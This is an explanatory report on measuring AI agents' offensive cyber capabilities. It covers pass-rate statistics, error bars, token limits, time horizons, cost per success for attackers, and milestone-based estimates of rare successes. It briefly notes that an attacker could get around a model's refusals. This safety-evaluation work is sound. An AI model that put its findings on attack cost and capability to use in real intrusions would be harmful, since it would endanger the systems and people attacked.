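AISI's two ranges with ten attempts each correspond to the second row. Doubling the attempts to 20 per range would reduce the variance by 8%, while building two more ranges would halve it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same distinction and notes that a tester cannot directly observe the uncertainty from the choice of questions by rerunning a fixed set. Repeated runs may therefore give very consistent scores even if the test is unrepresentative.

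Repeating tasks may help even less with real agents than Miller's example suggests. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical method from AISI, analysed attempts at GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general AI assistants. On most tasks, the models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt, so W is close to zero and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. But each model made only about ten attempts per task, and ten failures are compatible with a pass rate of up to 26%, so some tasks with no successes may have a low pass rate rather than zero. A low pass rate on those tasks hardly affects an average score, but it could be the most important thing in the data if they test a dangerous capability.

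Spreading attempts over more tasks also helps a tester who only wants to know whether a model can do anything dangerous. Suppose a model has a 50% pass rate on one of ten tasks and no chance on the others. Ten attempts at one randomly chosen task would produce at least one pass only about 10% of the time, compared with 50% for one attempt at each task.

If new tasks cost nothing, the tester should always choose a new task over a repeat. But an expert has to build each cyber range. If building a task costs F dollars and an attempt costs c dollars, the most precise average for a given budget comes from

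attempts per task = √((W / B) × (F / c))

With Miller's values, the best number of attempts on a range that cost $50,000 to build would be about 34 at $85 per attempt, but only six at $2,600. If W were a fifth of B, because the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails, the best number at $85 would be about 11. The building cost is only an example, but the calculation shows why ten attempts can be sensible for an expensive range and wasteful for a cheap puzzle. The calculation does not account for rare successes. A tester worried about one catastrophic attack may reasonably spend the whole budget on that task.

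*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that testers report the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between tasks, B / (B + W). It is one third in Miller's example and close to 1 when models always pass or always fail a given task. The same idea applies to comparing configurations of an agent, as in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026). If a share r of the variance in single attempts comes from real differences between configurations, those differences make up 80% of the variance in average scores after 4(1 − r)/r attempts with each configuration. That is four attempts when r is 0.5 and 16 when it is 0.2.

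AISI leaves the ranges out of its time-horizon estimates because it has only two. It bases those estimates on its larger collection of short cyber tasks, and it calculates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of both tasks and attempts. Even that collection has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. When AISI later compared open models (which anyone can download) with closed ones, it again treated the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks.

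Neither calculation covers the gap between a test and the real world. Miller's formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample, but experts design cyber ranges rather than drawing them at random from the world's company networks. They may leave out features that would stop or help a model, so the formula probably understates how uncertain a tester should be about real attacks.

### The debate over error bars

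Many published scores have no error bars at all. Miller, who works at Anthropic, wanted to change that with methods simple enough for routine use. The basic method estimates the standard error as

√(p(1 − p) / n)

with the observed share in place of p, and then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Miller also showed how to adjust for related questions, such as several about the same passage of text. On one reading test this made the standard error three times as large.

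Miller had large question-and-answer tests in mind. In one example, a tester needs 969 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points between two models. That figure is a mistake, since the example's own assumptions give about 727, but either number is far more cyber ranges than anyone could build.

The simple method is unreliable with small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 tests with between 3 and 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true pass rate. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For one success in ten, the simple method gives a range from −9% to 29%, which includes impossible negative rates. For no successes in ten, it gives a range of exactly zero, so a tester who reported it would be claiming that ten failures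 prove the model is safe.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing the exact interval with either the Wilson interval, which runs from 11% to 60% for three successes in ten, or a Bayesian interval that treats all pass rates as equally likely beforehand, which runs from 11% to 61%. They consider the exact interval too cautious because it usually contains the true pass rate more often than its stated confidence level requires, and they make the same criticism of Fisher's test. That caution has some value in safety testing, because after a series of failures a wider interval leaves more room for a capability that the test missed. The choice makes little practical difference here, since all three intervals cover about half of the possible range.

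The disagreement with Luettgau and colleagues goes deeper. They agree that error bars are an improvement but argue that conventional methods need at least 20 to 30 results per group, while agent tests often produce fewer because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. They propose hierarchical Bayesian models, which analyse all tasks together and let the results on one task inform the estimate for another. This is called partial pooling. In its simplest form, the estimate for one task is

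(a + successes) / (a + b + attempts)

where a and b are imaginary successes and failures that represent what the other tasks suggest. A task with few attempts depends heavily on a and b, while a task with many attempts depends mostly on its own results. The full method also estimates how similar the tasks are and how uncertain that similarity is.

Partial pooling can get more information from an expensive test, but it can also understate an unexpected result. Suppose a model fails nearly all related tasks, so that a is 0.5 and b is 9.5, and then solves a new range in three of ten attempts. The pooled estimate is 17.5%, not 30%. This is reasonable if the three successes were partly luck, but misleading if the model has acquired a narrow new skill. Two ranges also provide very little information about how similar ranges are, so the estimate would depend mostly on the prior. The method is more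 useful for AISI's dozens of short tasks than for The Last Ones and Cooling Tower.

Luettgau and colleagues also criticise safety rules that treat a threshold as a single number. If a regulator sets the threshold at 25%, it makes little sense to call a model that scores 24.9% harmless and one that scores 25.1% dangerous. A Bayesian analysis can instead give the probability that a model's pass rate is above the threshold. If all pass rates are assumed equally likely before testing, three successes in ten attempts give a 71% probability that the pass rate exceeds 25%, and six successes give 99%. The regulator still has to decide how high that probability must be to require stronger safeguards.

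Some of the proposed rules for comparing models work badly with small samples. Luettgau and colleagues suggest calling two models equivalent when the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. A model with five successes in ten would then count as equivalent to a model with 50 in 100, even though the first model's pass rate could be anywhere from 23% to 77%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when two intervals do not overlap, which can be too strict. In July 2026 the British and American public testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had solved The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the best American model had solved it seven times. The Bayesian intervals for these results overlap slightly, between 39% and 41%, but Fisher's test finds a significant difference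 (p = 0.02), so ten attempts are enough to detect a gap that large.

Researchers have not settled on one school of statistics. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, use a hierarchical Bayesian model that also groups similar questions automatically. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a statistics package, mostly keeps to conventional methods, though one of its recommendations for intervals favours a Bayesian approach. It treats the dispute as much less important than the common practice of reporting no uncertainty at all. That seems right for a result such as three successes in ten attempts, because every sound method gives a wide interval and it would be a mistake to treat 30% as a precise measurement.

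### What partial progress adds

Scoring an attempt only as a success or failure discards most of what happens over millions of tokens, while counting completed steps keeps some of it. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, more than halfway.

Step counts are most useful before any model succeeds. Claude Opus 4.6 and a weaker model might both score zero out of ten, but an average of 16 steps against 5 would show which was closer to finishing. The counts also help with the older models that had only five full-length attempts, such as Claude Opus 4.5. In later tests it got about as far as GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that averaged 11 steps. Five failures alone could not rule out a 40% chance of finishing, but a model that usually stops a third of the way through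 is unlikely to have a chance that high. Its pass rate could still be 2% or 3%.

The steps within an attempt do not count as separate attempts because their results are closely related. An agent that gets stuck at step 11, for example, automatically misses the 21 steps after it. Treating ten attempts at 32 steps as 320 independent results would understate Mythos Preview's margin of error, putting it at only about five percentage points. AISI's graphs shade the area between each model's worst and best attempt, which is not a confidence interval. That area tends to grow as a tester adds attempts, so a model with five attempts may look more consistent than it is.

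Better methods treat the furthest point reached as a single graded result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with human participants, modelled the last step each person completed and estimated whether AI help improved the odds of getting further. The framework in *Don't Pass@k* can also give partial credit, with uncertainty intervals for the average score. A tester could apply either approach to the nine milestones that group the 32 steps of The Last Ones.

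Even a precise average number of completed steps would not give the model's chance of finishing, because the steps differ in difficulty. A model that always reaches step 30 but can never do step 31 has a pass rate of zero, while one that usually fails at step 5 might finish whenever it gets past that step. AISI notes that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot sustain a long attack. A tester could distinguish these explanations by starting new attempts just after the step where earlier ones stopped. If the model then finished, that one step was probably the obstacle, and a small improvement in the skill it requires could let a model that had never finished do so often.

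## AISI's cyber tasks at larger budgets: what a spending limit per attempt hides

An agent may fail to reach the goal because it lacks a skill or because the tester stopped it too soon. In early 2026 AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, investigated the second possibility by letting agents work on some of their private cyber tasks for much longer than testers usually allow. These tasks are shorter than The Last Ones. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each turn being one pass through the loop in which the model acts and sees the result.

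### Fifty million tokens per attempt

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains why testers had kept token limits low. Earlier models lost track of their work, struggled to recover from mistakes and soon stopped making progress, so a higher limit mostly increased the cost. That began to change with models released in November 2025, which made good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers normally allowed. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

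The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The chance that ten attempts would all fail is 60% at the lower limit and 3% at the higher one. The success rate in this example rises by about 5.4 points per doubling, so at the same rate the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%.

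The long attempts were fairly cheap, costing AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Irregular paid less than $1 on average for its easier tasks, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few.

AISI cautions that it made too few attempts to measure the pass rates precisely. Chance may also account for part of the 8%. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task early in each attempt, a test with five attempts will show no early success about a third of the time. But a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded all these tasks as unsolved.

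### Where extra tokens helped and where they did not

AISI's wider study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. It also drew on existing results from 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. Each model made five attempts per task under each set of conditions. On the five non-cyber benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the software ended the attempt if the model kept submitting the same answer.

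The table compares the usual limit for each of the five benchmarks with the limit AISI used. Where the usual limit varies, the table shows the highest. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in tokens, because AISI raised some limits much more than others.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | AISI's limit | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
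| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained little mainly because its limit rose by only 37%, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, however, even a 625-fold increase had almost no effect. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because AISI used only 12 of its tasks, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two tasks. In the capture-the-flag tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

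Extra tokens probably help most when an agent can check its own work. An intruder can see at once whether a password works, but a model giving medical advice gets no such signal. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from extra tokens was 15.5 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right and 8.3 when it did not. Without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on HealthBench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath ended because the model was repeating itself, so a higher limit would not have helped them. On TerminalBench, about a third ran out of tokens.

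Other researchers have found that more tokens help little on some software tasks. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), raising Claude Opus 4.5's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its estimated time horizon. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared repeated attempts at 500 coding tasks and found that attempts that used more tokens were not more successful. That does not show that testers can safely lower their limits, because an agent that gets lost uses more tokens than one that finds the answer quickly. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found that scores on standard benchmarks levelled off past some number of tokens in every period studied, though that number generally grew over time.

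Testers therefore can't assume they know whether raising the spending limit will reveal more. But for cyber tasks, there is strong evidence that low limits hide successes.

### Why a limit cuts off the longest tasks first

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* looked for the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The relationship was roughly a power law:

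tokens needed = k × tᵃ

Here t is the time a skilled person takes, k is a constant, and a is about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if a is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if a is 0.7. For each task, AISI used the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens, so the pattern does not simply reflect agents wasting tokens on long tasks.

Individual tasks vary widely around this trend. AISI also says that minute-long tasks take thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks millions and week-long tasks billions, which is much steeper growth than the fitted formula gives. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so with an exponent of 1, a week-long task would need 2,400 times as many tokens as a minute-long one. In AISI's examples, it needs a million times as many.

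A low limit may give an agent plenty of tokens for a half-hour task but far too few for a ten-hour one. The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have seen no successes, no matter how many attempts they paid for.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more because a task is longer from spending more to get better results on the same task. It predicts that the cost of a success will grow in proportion to the task's length up to a point that depends on the model, after which each further improvement will cost more than the last. The distinction matters when choosing a spending limit because an agent making steady progress on a long task needs more tokens to finish, while one at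 the edge of its ability may use ten times as many and still fail.

### How to count an attempt that the tester stopped

When a token limit ends an attempt, the tester knows only that the agent had not succeeded by then. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Recording the attempt as a failure is correct for measuring what the model can do within the limit, but not what it can do at all.

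In a hypothetical set of ten attempts, each limited to 10 million tokens, two succeed, three end when the agent gives up, and five reach the limit. The observed success rate is 20%. If the five unfinished attempts had continued, the rate could have been anywhere from 20% to 70%. Excluding them gives two successes in five, or 40%, but this assumes they would have succeeded at the same rate as the attempts that finished. They may have taken longer because the agent was stuck, or because it was following a longer route that would have worked.

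Results from several limits can narrow the range. Suppose that a tester stops 15 attempts at 10 million tokens and lets five more run to 50 million, and that no agent gives up. Four of the 20 succeed within the first 10 million tokens, including one of the five long attempts. Of the four long attempts still running, two succeed before 50 million. Counting every unfinished attempt as a failure gives six successes in 20, or 30%. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool for censored data, instead multiplies the share that had not succeeded by 10 million tokens by the share of the remaining attempts that still had not succeeded by 50 million:

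pass rate at 50 million tokens = 1 − (16/20) × (2/4) = 60%

The simple count is half as large because it treats 12 attempts that never got past 10 million tokens as failures at 50 million. The 60% is still a rough estimate because the second fraction comes from only four attempts. It would be too high if the tester had extended only the attempts that looked promising.

If all attempts run to the same high limit, the results need no correction. AISI records how many tokens each successful attempt used before it succeeded. The share of all attempts that succeeded within 10 million tokens is the score for a 10-million-token limit, so one long test provides the scores for every shorter limit. In a July 2026 review of ways to measure agents, METR warned that this works only if agents would behave the same way under a shorter limit. An agent that knows it has little time may skip the careful planning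 that a longer attempt allows.

### The effect on time horizons

Cutting off long tasks has a large effect on a model's time horizon. To estimate it, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve to the success rates on tasks of different lengths. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the curve as

pass rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

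A hypothetical model has an h of eight hours and a β of 1. Its successes typically use 5 million tokens per hour of human time, ranging from half to twice that number and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The table shows what a tester would observe on average.

| Time for a person | Typical tokens for a success | Pass rate, no limit | Pass rate at 50 million tokens | Pass rate at 10 million tokens |
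|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 million | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| 2 hours | 10 million | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| 4 hours | 20 million | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| 8 hours | 40 million | 50% | 33% | 0% |

The observed pass rate drops below 50% at eight hours with no limit, at about six hours with the 50-million-token limit, and at 1.7 hours with the 10-million-token limit. Suppose the next model can manage tasks twice as long, so h rises to 16 hours, but uses as many tokens per hour of human time as before. At 10 million tokens, its measured horizon would rise only from 1.7 to 1.8 hours, so the tester would miss nearly all the progress.

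AISI found a similar pattern in its own results. It estimated the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time on its short cyber tasks, counting only successes within each token limit. For the strongest models, the estimate was about two hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to four hours. The estimates grew six- to sevenfold, although the limit rose 20-fold and the power law alone would allow tasks at least 20 times as long. The models must therefore have failed many longer tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens.

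The limit also changes the apparent speed of progress. AISI had earlier estimated, at 2.5 million tokens, that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. As a rough illustration, a trend 60% steeper than the earlier estimate would mean doubling every 2.9 months, or a 17-fold increase in a year instead of a sixfold one. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

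The 14-hour estimate is shaky because it exceeds the longest task in AISI's set, which takes a person 12 hours according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. METR likewise calls its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded in nearly all attempts at the longest tasks even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with an 80% horizon of two hours. ITPro also reports AISI's view that its tests are now too short to show at what task length the models would start to become unreliable.

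AISI kept the 2.5-million-token limit for its regular comparisons partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. Longer tasks would let AISI distinguish between strong models without restricting their token use.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar effect. It estimated GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon at roughly three hours with a limit of 2 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the same research, reports that repeating the failed attempts at 10 million tokens raised the estimate from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Part of this rise may come from giving the model a second chance. At a 30% pass rate, repeating only the failures would raise the share of successes to 51%, even with no extra tokens. A fair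 comparison would repeat the successful attempts as well.

### Many short attempts or a few long ones

A tester with a fixed sum has to choose between longer attempts and more of them. With B tokens in total and a limit of L per attempt, it can make B/L attempts. If p(L) is the pass rate at that limit, the chance of seeing no success at all is

(1 − p(L))^(B/L)

The next table uses invented pass rates for two tasks and a total of 500 million tokens. The first task is a puzzle that an agent either solves early through a lucky idea or almost never solves. The second is a long attack that no agent can finish within 10 million tokens. Every attempt is assumed to use its full token limit.

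| Limit per attempt | Attempts | Puzzle: pass rate | Puzzle: chance of a success | Long attack: pass rate | Long attack: chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 100 | 3% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 million | 50 | 4% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 million | 10 | 6% | 46% | 20% | 89% |
| 100 million | 5 | 6% | 27% | 45% | 95% |

A hundred short attempts would almost certainly show the model solving the puzzle but could never show the long attack. Five very long attempts would probably show the attack and miss the puzzle. A tester that does not know which kind of task it has can use half the tokens on 50 attempts of 5 million tokens each and half on five attempts of 50 million. This gives an 84% chance of seeing the puzzle solved and a 67% chance of seeing the attack succeed. Each chance is lower than the best design for that task would give, but the tester avoids a design that is certain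 to miss one of the two.

When pass rates are low, the best token limit per attempt (L) for seeing at least one success is the one with the highest pass rate per token, p(L)/L. This limit also minimizes the expected number of tokens per success. If a task's pass rate rises with the logarithm of tokens after a starting point L₀, the best limit is about 2.7 times L₀. On The Last Ones, where successes begin at 30 million tokens, that would be about 80 million.

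This rule applies to one task at a time. A set of tasks may show its first successes at 100,000 tokens, but a limit of 270,000 would still exclude all the long tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that the number of tokens needed to solve any one task varies relatively little on a logarithmic scale. The pass rate on a task therefore climbs over a fairly narrow range of tokens, and extra attempts limited to fewer tokens than that are nearly useless. The average over many tasks rises smoothly because the climbs begin at different points.

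AISI divided the same number of tokens among one, two, five or ten attempts on its five non-cyber benchmarks. Compared with one long attempt, ten short ones raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench and from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On the last two, short attempts did better only when the total token budget was close to the highest AISI tested. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with one long attempt.

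Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to give the same result. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the results had been independent. METR makes six attempts per task, so most repeats gave the same result as the first attempt. This is a reason to spend on longer attempts rather than more repeats, though six failures are still consistent with a pass rate of up to 39%.

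### Curves, minimum budgets and forecasts

AISI recommends reporting a curve of success against tokens instead of a single score, so that readers can see whether the model was still improving when the test ended. The low end of the curve shows what an attacker with little money could do, and the high end shows what a well-funded one could do. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running one standard collection of tests falls about 73-fold a year, so attackers with little money may soon be able to afford the high end too. AISI checked 61 published sources and found that 42 gave no token limit and 34 did not say how many attempts the tester made per task.

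AISI is also working to define "minimum informative budgets", meaning limits high enough that a model has stopped solving new tasks as tokens increase. The wider study offers one possible test, which treats a curve as nearly flat if success is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling. For a model that makes five attempts at each of the 71 cyber tasks, that allows only one new success between 25 million and 50 million tokens, so a single lucky attempt could decide whether the limit looks sufficient.

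A flat curve can also mislead at small budgets. On The Last Ones, the share of completed attempts would be zero at 5 million, 10 million and 20 million tokens, which looks like a lack of ability. The tester can check this by estimating from the task's length how many tokens it needs. If one-hour tasks take about 2 million tokens, AISI's power law suggests 11 to 24 million for a 12-hour task, so a failure at a limit of 10 million would not show whether the model lacks the ability. These are typical values, so the limit would need to be well above them to allow for slow attempts.

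AISI's wider study can also miss capabilities because it counts a task as within a model's reach only if at least two attempts succeed, a rule meant to exclude lucky results. A model that solves a task 10% of the time would meet that standard in only 8% of five-attempt tests. The rule is sensible for measuring general progress, but a tester looking for a dangerous capability should also report single successes.

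A limit that is sufficient for one model may be too low for the next. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr gives the example of PaperBench, where agents and people tried to reproduce machine-learning papers. The people had four times as long and scored about twice as high as the best agent. Giving the agents less time was perhaps reasonable in April 2025, when the strongest models stopped improving after a few hours, but it would disadvantage models that can work for longer.

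Testing every new model with 50 million tokens per attempt is expensive, so AISI wants to predict the results from shorter attempts. Jorgensen and colleagues have shown that this partly works. They used a Bayesian method to estimate how success on each task grows with tokens, and found that 20 attempts stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next. The full test has five attempts at each of 107 tasks and could use 26.75 billion tokens. Even 20 short attempts at every task would use at most 2.1 billion, or 8% as many.

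Telling two generations of models apart is much easier than predicting what the newer one will do at 50 million tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues found that it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve from short attempts and older models' results, and AISI still lists forecasting as an open question. A cheap forecast could help a tester decide which models deserve a full test, but it is least accurate on tasks no earlier model has solved, where a new danger would first appear.

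## Irregular's cyber challenges: success rates too low to see in a small test

A model that solves a task once in about 60 attempts will usually fail every attempt in a test of ten, but someone who can pay for 200 attempts will probably get at least one success. Irregular, which worked with AISI on longer cyber attempts, gives two examples of such rare successes and their cost in *When Success Rates Mislead*.

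### The price of one success

In one challenge, a model had to exploit an encryption scheme that the target used incorrectly. It succeeded in 1.7% of attempts, which cost an average of $3.81 each. In the other, it had to move between machines on a network and exploit a publicly known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of attempts, at $40.18 each.

Irregular proposes judging such results by their expected cost per success, the measure that OpenAI also recommends. If an attempt costs c on average and the pass rate is p, then

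expected cost per success = c / p

This gives $224 for the encryption challenge and $965 for the network challenge. The formula works because an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, which is about 59 attempts for the encryption challenge and 24 for the network challenge.

Irregular argues that this cost matters most when judging the threat from criminals with limited money who attack many systems and need only occasional success. A failed cyberattack often leaves the target unchanged, and defenders must pick out serious attempts from a mass of harmless traffic. Irregular would treat a challenge as practically solved once these attackers can afford a success. A low success rate may also soon rise. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a marked increase in success on difficult private challenges that models had almost never solved before.

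When a model never succeeds, Irregular wants testers to report how much they spent before giving up. By the rule of three, if many failed attempts cost T in total, the tester can be 95% confident that a success costs at least about T/3 on average. This lower limit is about $3,300 if the tester spent $10,000, but less than a dollar if the tester gave up after spending $2.

### Where the measure misleads

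The expected cost per success applies only if the attacker can keep trying. If a target allows only one attempt, the chance of success on the encryption challenge is 1.7% no matter how much money the attacker has. Irregular gives the example of a state-backed group attacking one well-defended system, where a failure could alert the defenders or close off the route. But an attacker who doesn't care which system they breach can make one attempt at each of 1,000 similar systems. That would cost $3,810 and produce about 17 successes, at the same $224 each.

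The figure also depends on current prices and the tester's setup. Irregular suggests reporting token counts so that readers can update the cost later, and allowing a margin for attackers with better tools. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, reports that about $36 of computing raised an agent's success rate on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40%. If the pass rate on the encryption challenge rose by 40%, from 1.7% to 2.4%, the cost per success would fall from $224 to $160. The $64 saved on the first success would be more than the $36 spent on the improvement.

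A high spending limit can make a success look more expensive than it needs to be. Successful attempts at the network challenge cost $7.15 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed attempts cost about $42. If an attacker gave up on every attempt at $15, and all the successes came before that point, the cost per success would fall from $965 to about $350. If the lower limit cut off half of the successes, the cost per success would still fall to about $710. AISI therefore suggests calculating the cost per success at several spending limits.

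Refusals can distort the figure in the other direction. In *Beyond Success Rate*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge, at $0.42, but solved only 9.4% of the challenges. It refused 106 of 117 attempts, and refusals cost very little because they end an attempt almost at once. GPT-5.5 cost $1.16 per solved challenge and solved 94.1%. An attacker who got around Sol's refusals would have to pay for full attempts at the challenges it had declined, so the $0.42 is a poor guide to what those attempts would cost.

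Averages over many tasks also hide how much more the hardest tasks cost, and those are often the ones a safety tester cares about. In the same comparison, DeepSeek v4 Flash cost $1.03 per solved challenge with a limit of $0.80 per attempt, and $1.45 with a limit of $2.10. The higher limit added about four solved challenges, at roughly $4.60 each.

Finally, the cost per success is very uncertain when the pass rate is based on very few successes. Irregular does not state how many attempts it made, but one success in 24 attempts would give 4.17%. If that was the result, the exact 95% interval would run from 0.1% to 21% for the pass rate and from about $190 to $38,000 for the cost per success.

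### What the tester must spend, and what attackers can

An attacker and a tester who make the same number of attempts under the same conditions have the same chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success covers 1/p attempts, which give a 63% chance of at least one success. By the rule of three, a 95% chance requires about 3/p attempts, which cost about three times as much. The table adds a hypothetical long task with the same pass rate as the encryption challenge and the same price per attempt as the most expensive MirrorCode attempt.

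| Task | Expected cost per success | Chance of a success in ten attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance | Cost of those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption challenge (1.7%, $3.81) | $224 | 16% | 175 | $667 |
| Network challenge (4.16%, $40.18) | $965 | 35% | 71 | $2,853 |
| Long task (1.7%, $2,600) | $153,000 | 16% | 175 | $455,000 |

A tester could easily afford either of Irregular's challenges, but doesn't know in advance which tasks have a low pass rate, and so has to pay for repeated attempts at all of them. Making 71 attempts at each of 100 tasks like the network challenge, with five models, would cost about $1.4 million.

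A tester who spent $26,000 on ten attempts at the long task would probably not see even one success. If 100 attackers each paid $5,200 for two attempts, each would have only a 3.4% chance of success, but there would be a 97% chance that at least one succeeded. Together they would spend $520,000. If the successful attacker then shared or sold a working method, later attacks could cost almost nothing.

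The rule of three shows how much a clean test can promise in this situation. If a tester spends T without seeing a success, the highest plausible pass rate is about 3c/T. Attackers who together spend A can make A/c attempts, so the number of successes they could expect is at most about

3A / T

If the tester spent $10,000 and attackers spend $100,000, the test result is compatible with as many as 30 successful attacks. To bring that upper limit below one, the tester would have to spend more than three times as much as all the attackers combined. This assumes that everyone pays the same price and that attackers have no better tools than the tester. A public tester seems unlikely to outspend a large criminal market by that much.

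A model may still be unable to solve most of the tasks it fails repeatedly. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, and the agent never solved 83 of them. Two modified versions of the agent then made eight attempts between them at each of those 83 tasks and solved seven, succeeding in 10 of 664 attempts. The average pass rate was about 1.5%, but the observed pass rate was higher on those seven tasks and zero on the other 76. A tester who could cheaply tell these two groups apart would not need to make hundreds of attempts at every task.

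### Multiplying the success rates of successive steps

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate a low pass rate in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent must complete in order. The tester starts several tries at the beginning of each step, as if the agent had already finished the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates:

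pass rate = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The starting points can come from a solution written by a person or from the agent's own successful tries.

Suppose the $2,600 task has five steps that cost $520 each, and the model passes each one 44.3% of the time. Its overall pass rate is 0.443⁵, or 1.7%. With $52,000, a tester could make 20 full attempts and have a 29% chance of seeing a success. The same money would buy 20 tries at each step, of which about nine would succeed. Multiplying the five step pass rates would give an estimate of the overall rate that is typically within about one percentage point of the true value. This is imprecise but far more informative than the zero successes that 20 full attempts would probably produce.

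Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both of Google DeepMind's methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024). They showed mathematically that the milestone estimate varies no more than the estimate from full attempts, if the tester makes as many tries at each step as full attempts. They then ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on ten short tasks, with 100 full attempts per task and 100 tries per step. When they counted a full attempt as successful only if the agent completed every step in the planned order, nine of the ten results fell within the method's confidence intervals. When they counted every attempt that reached the right final answer, only three did. The method underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks. The table shows five of them, along with results for expert best-of-N, the other method.

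| Task | Correct final answers in full attempts | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and run a program | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Write a chain of number scripts | 76% | 67% | 14% |
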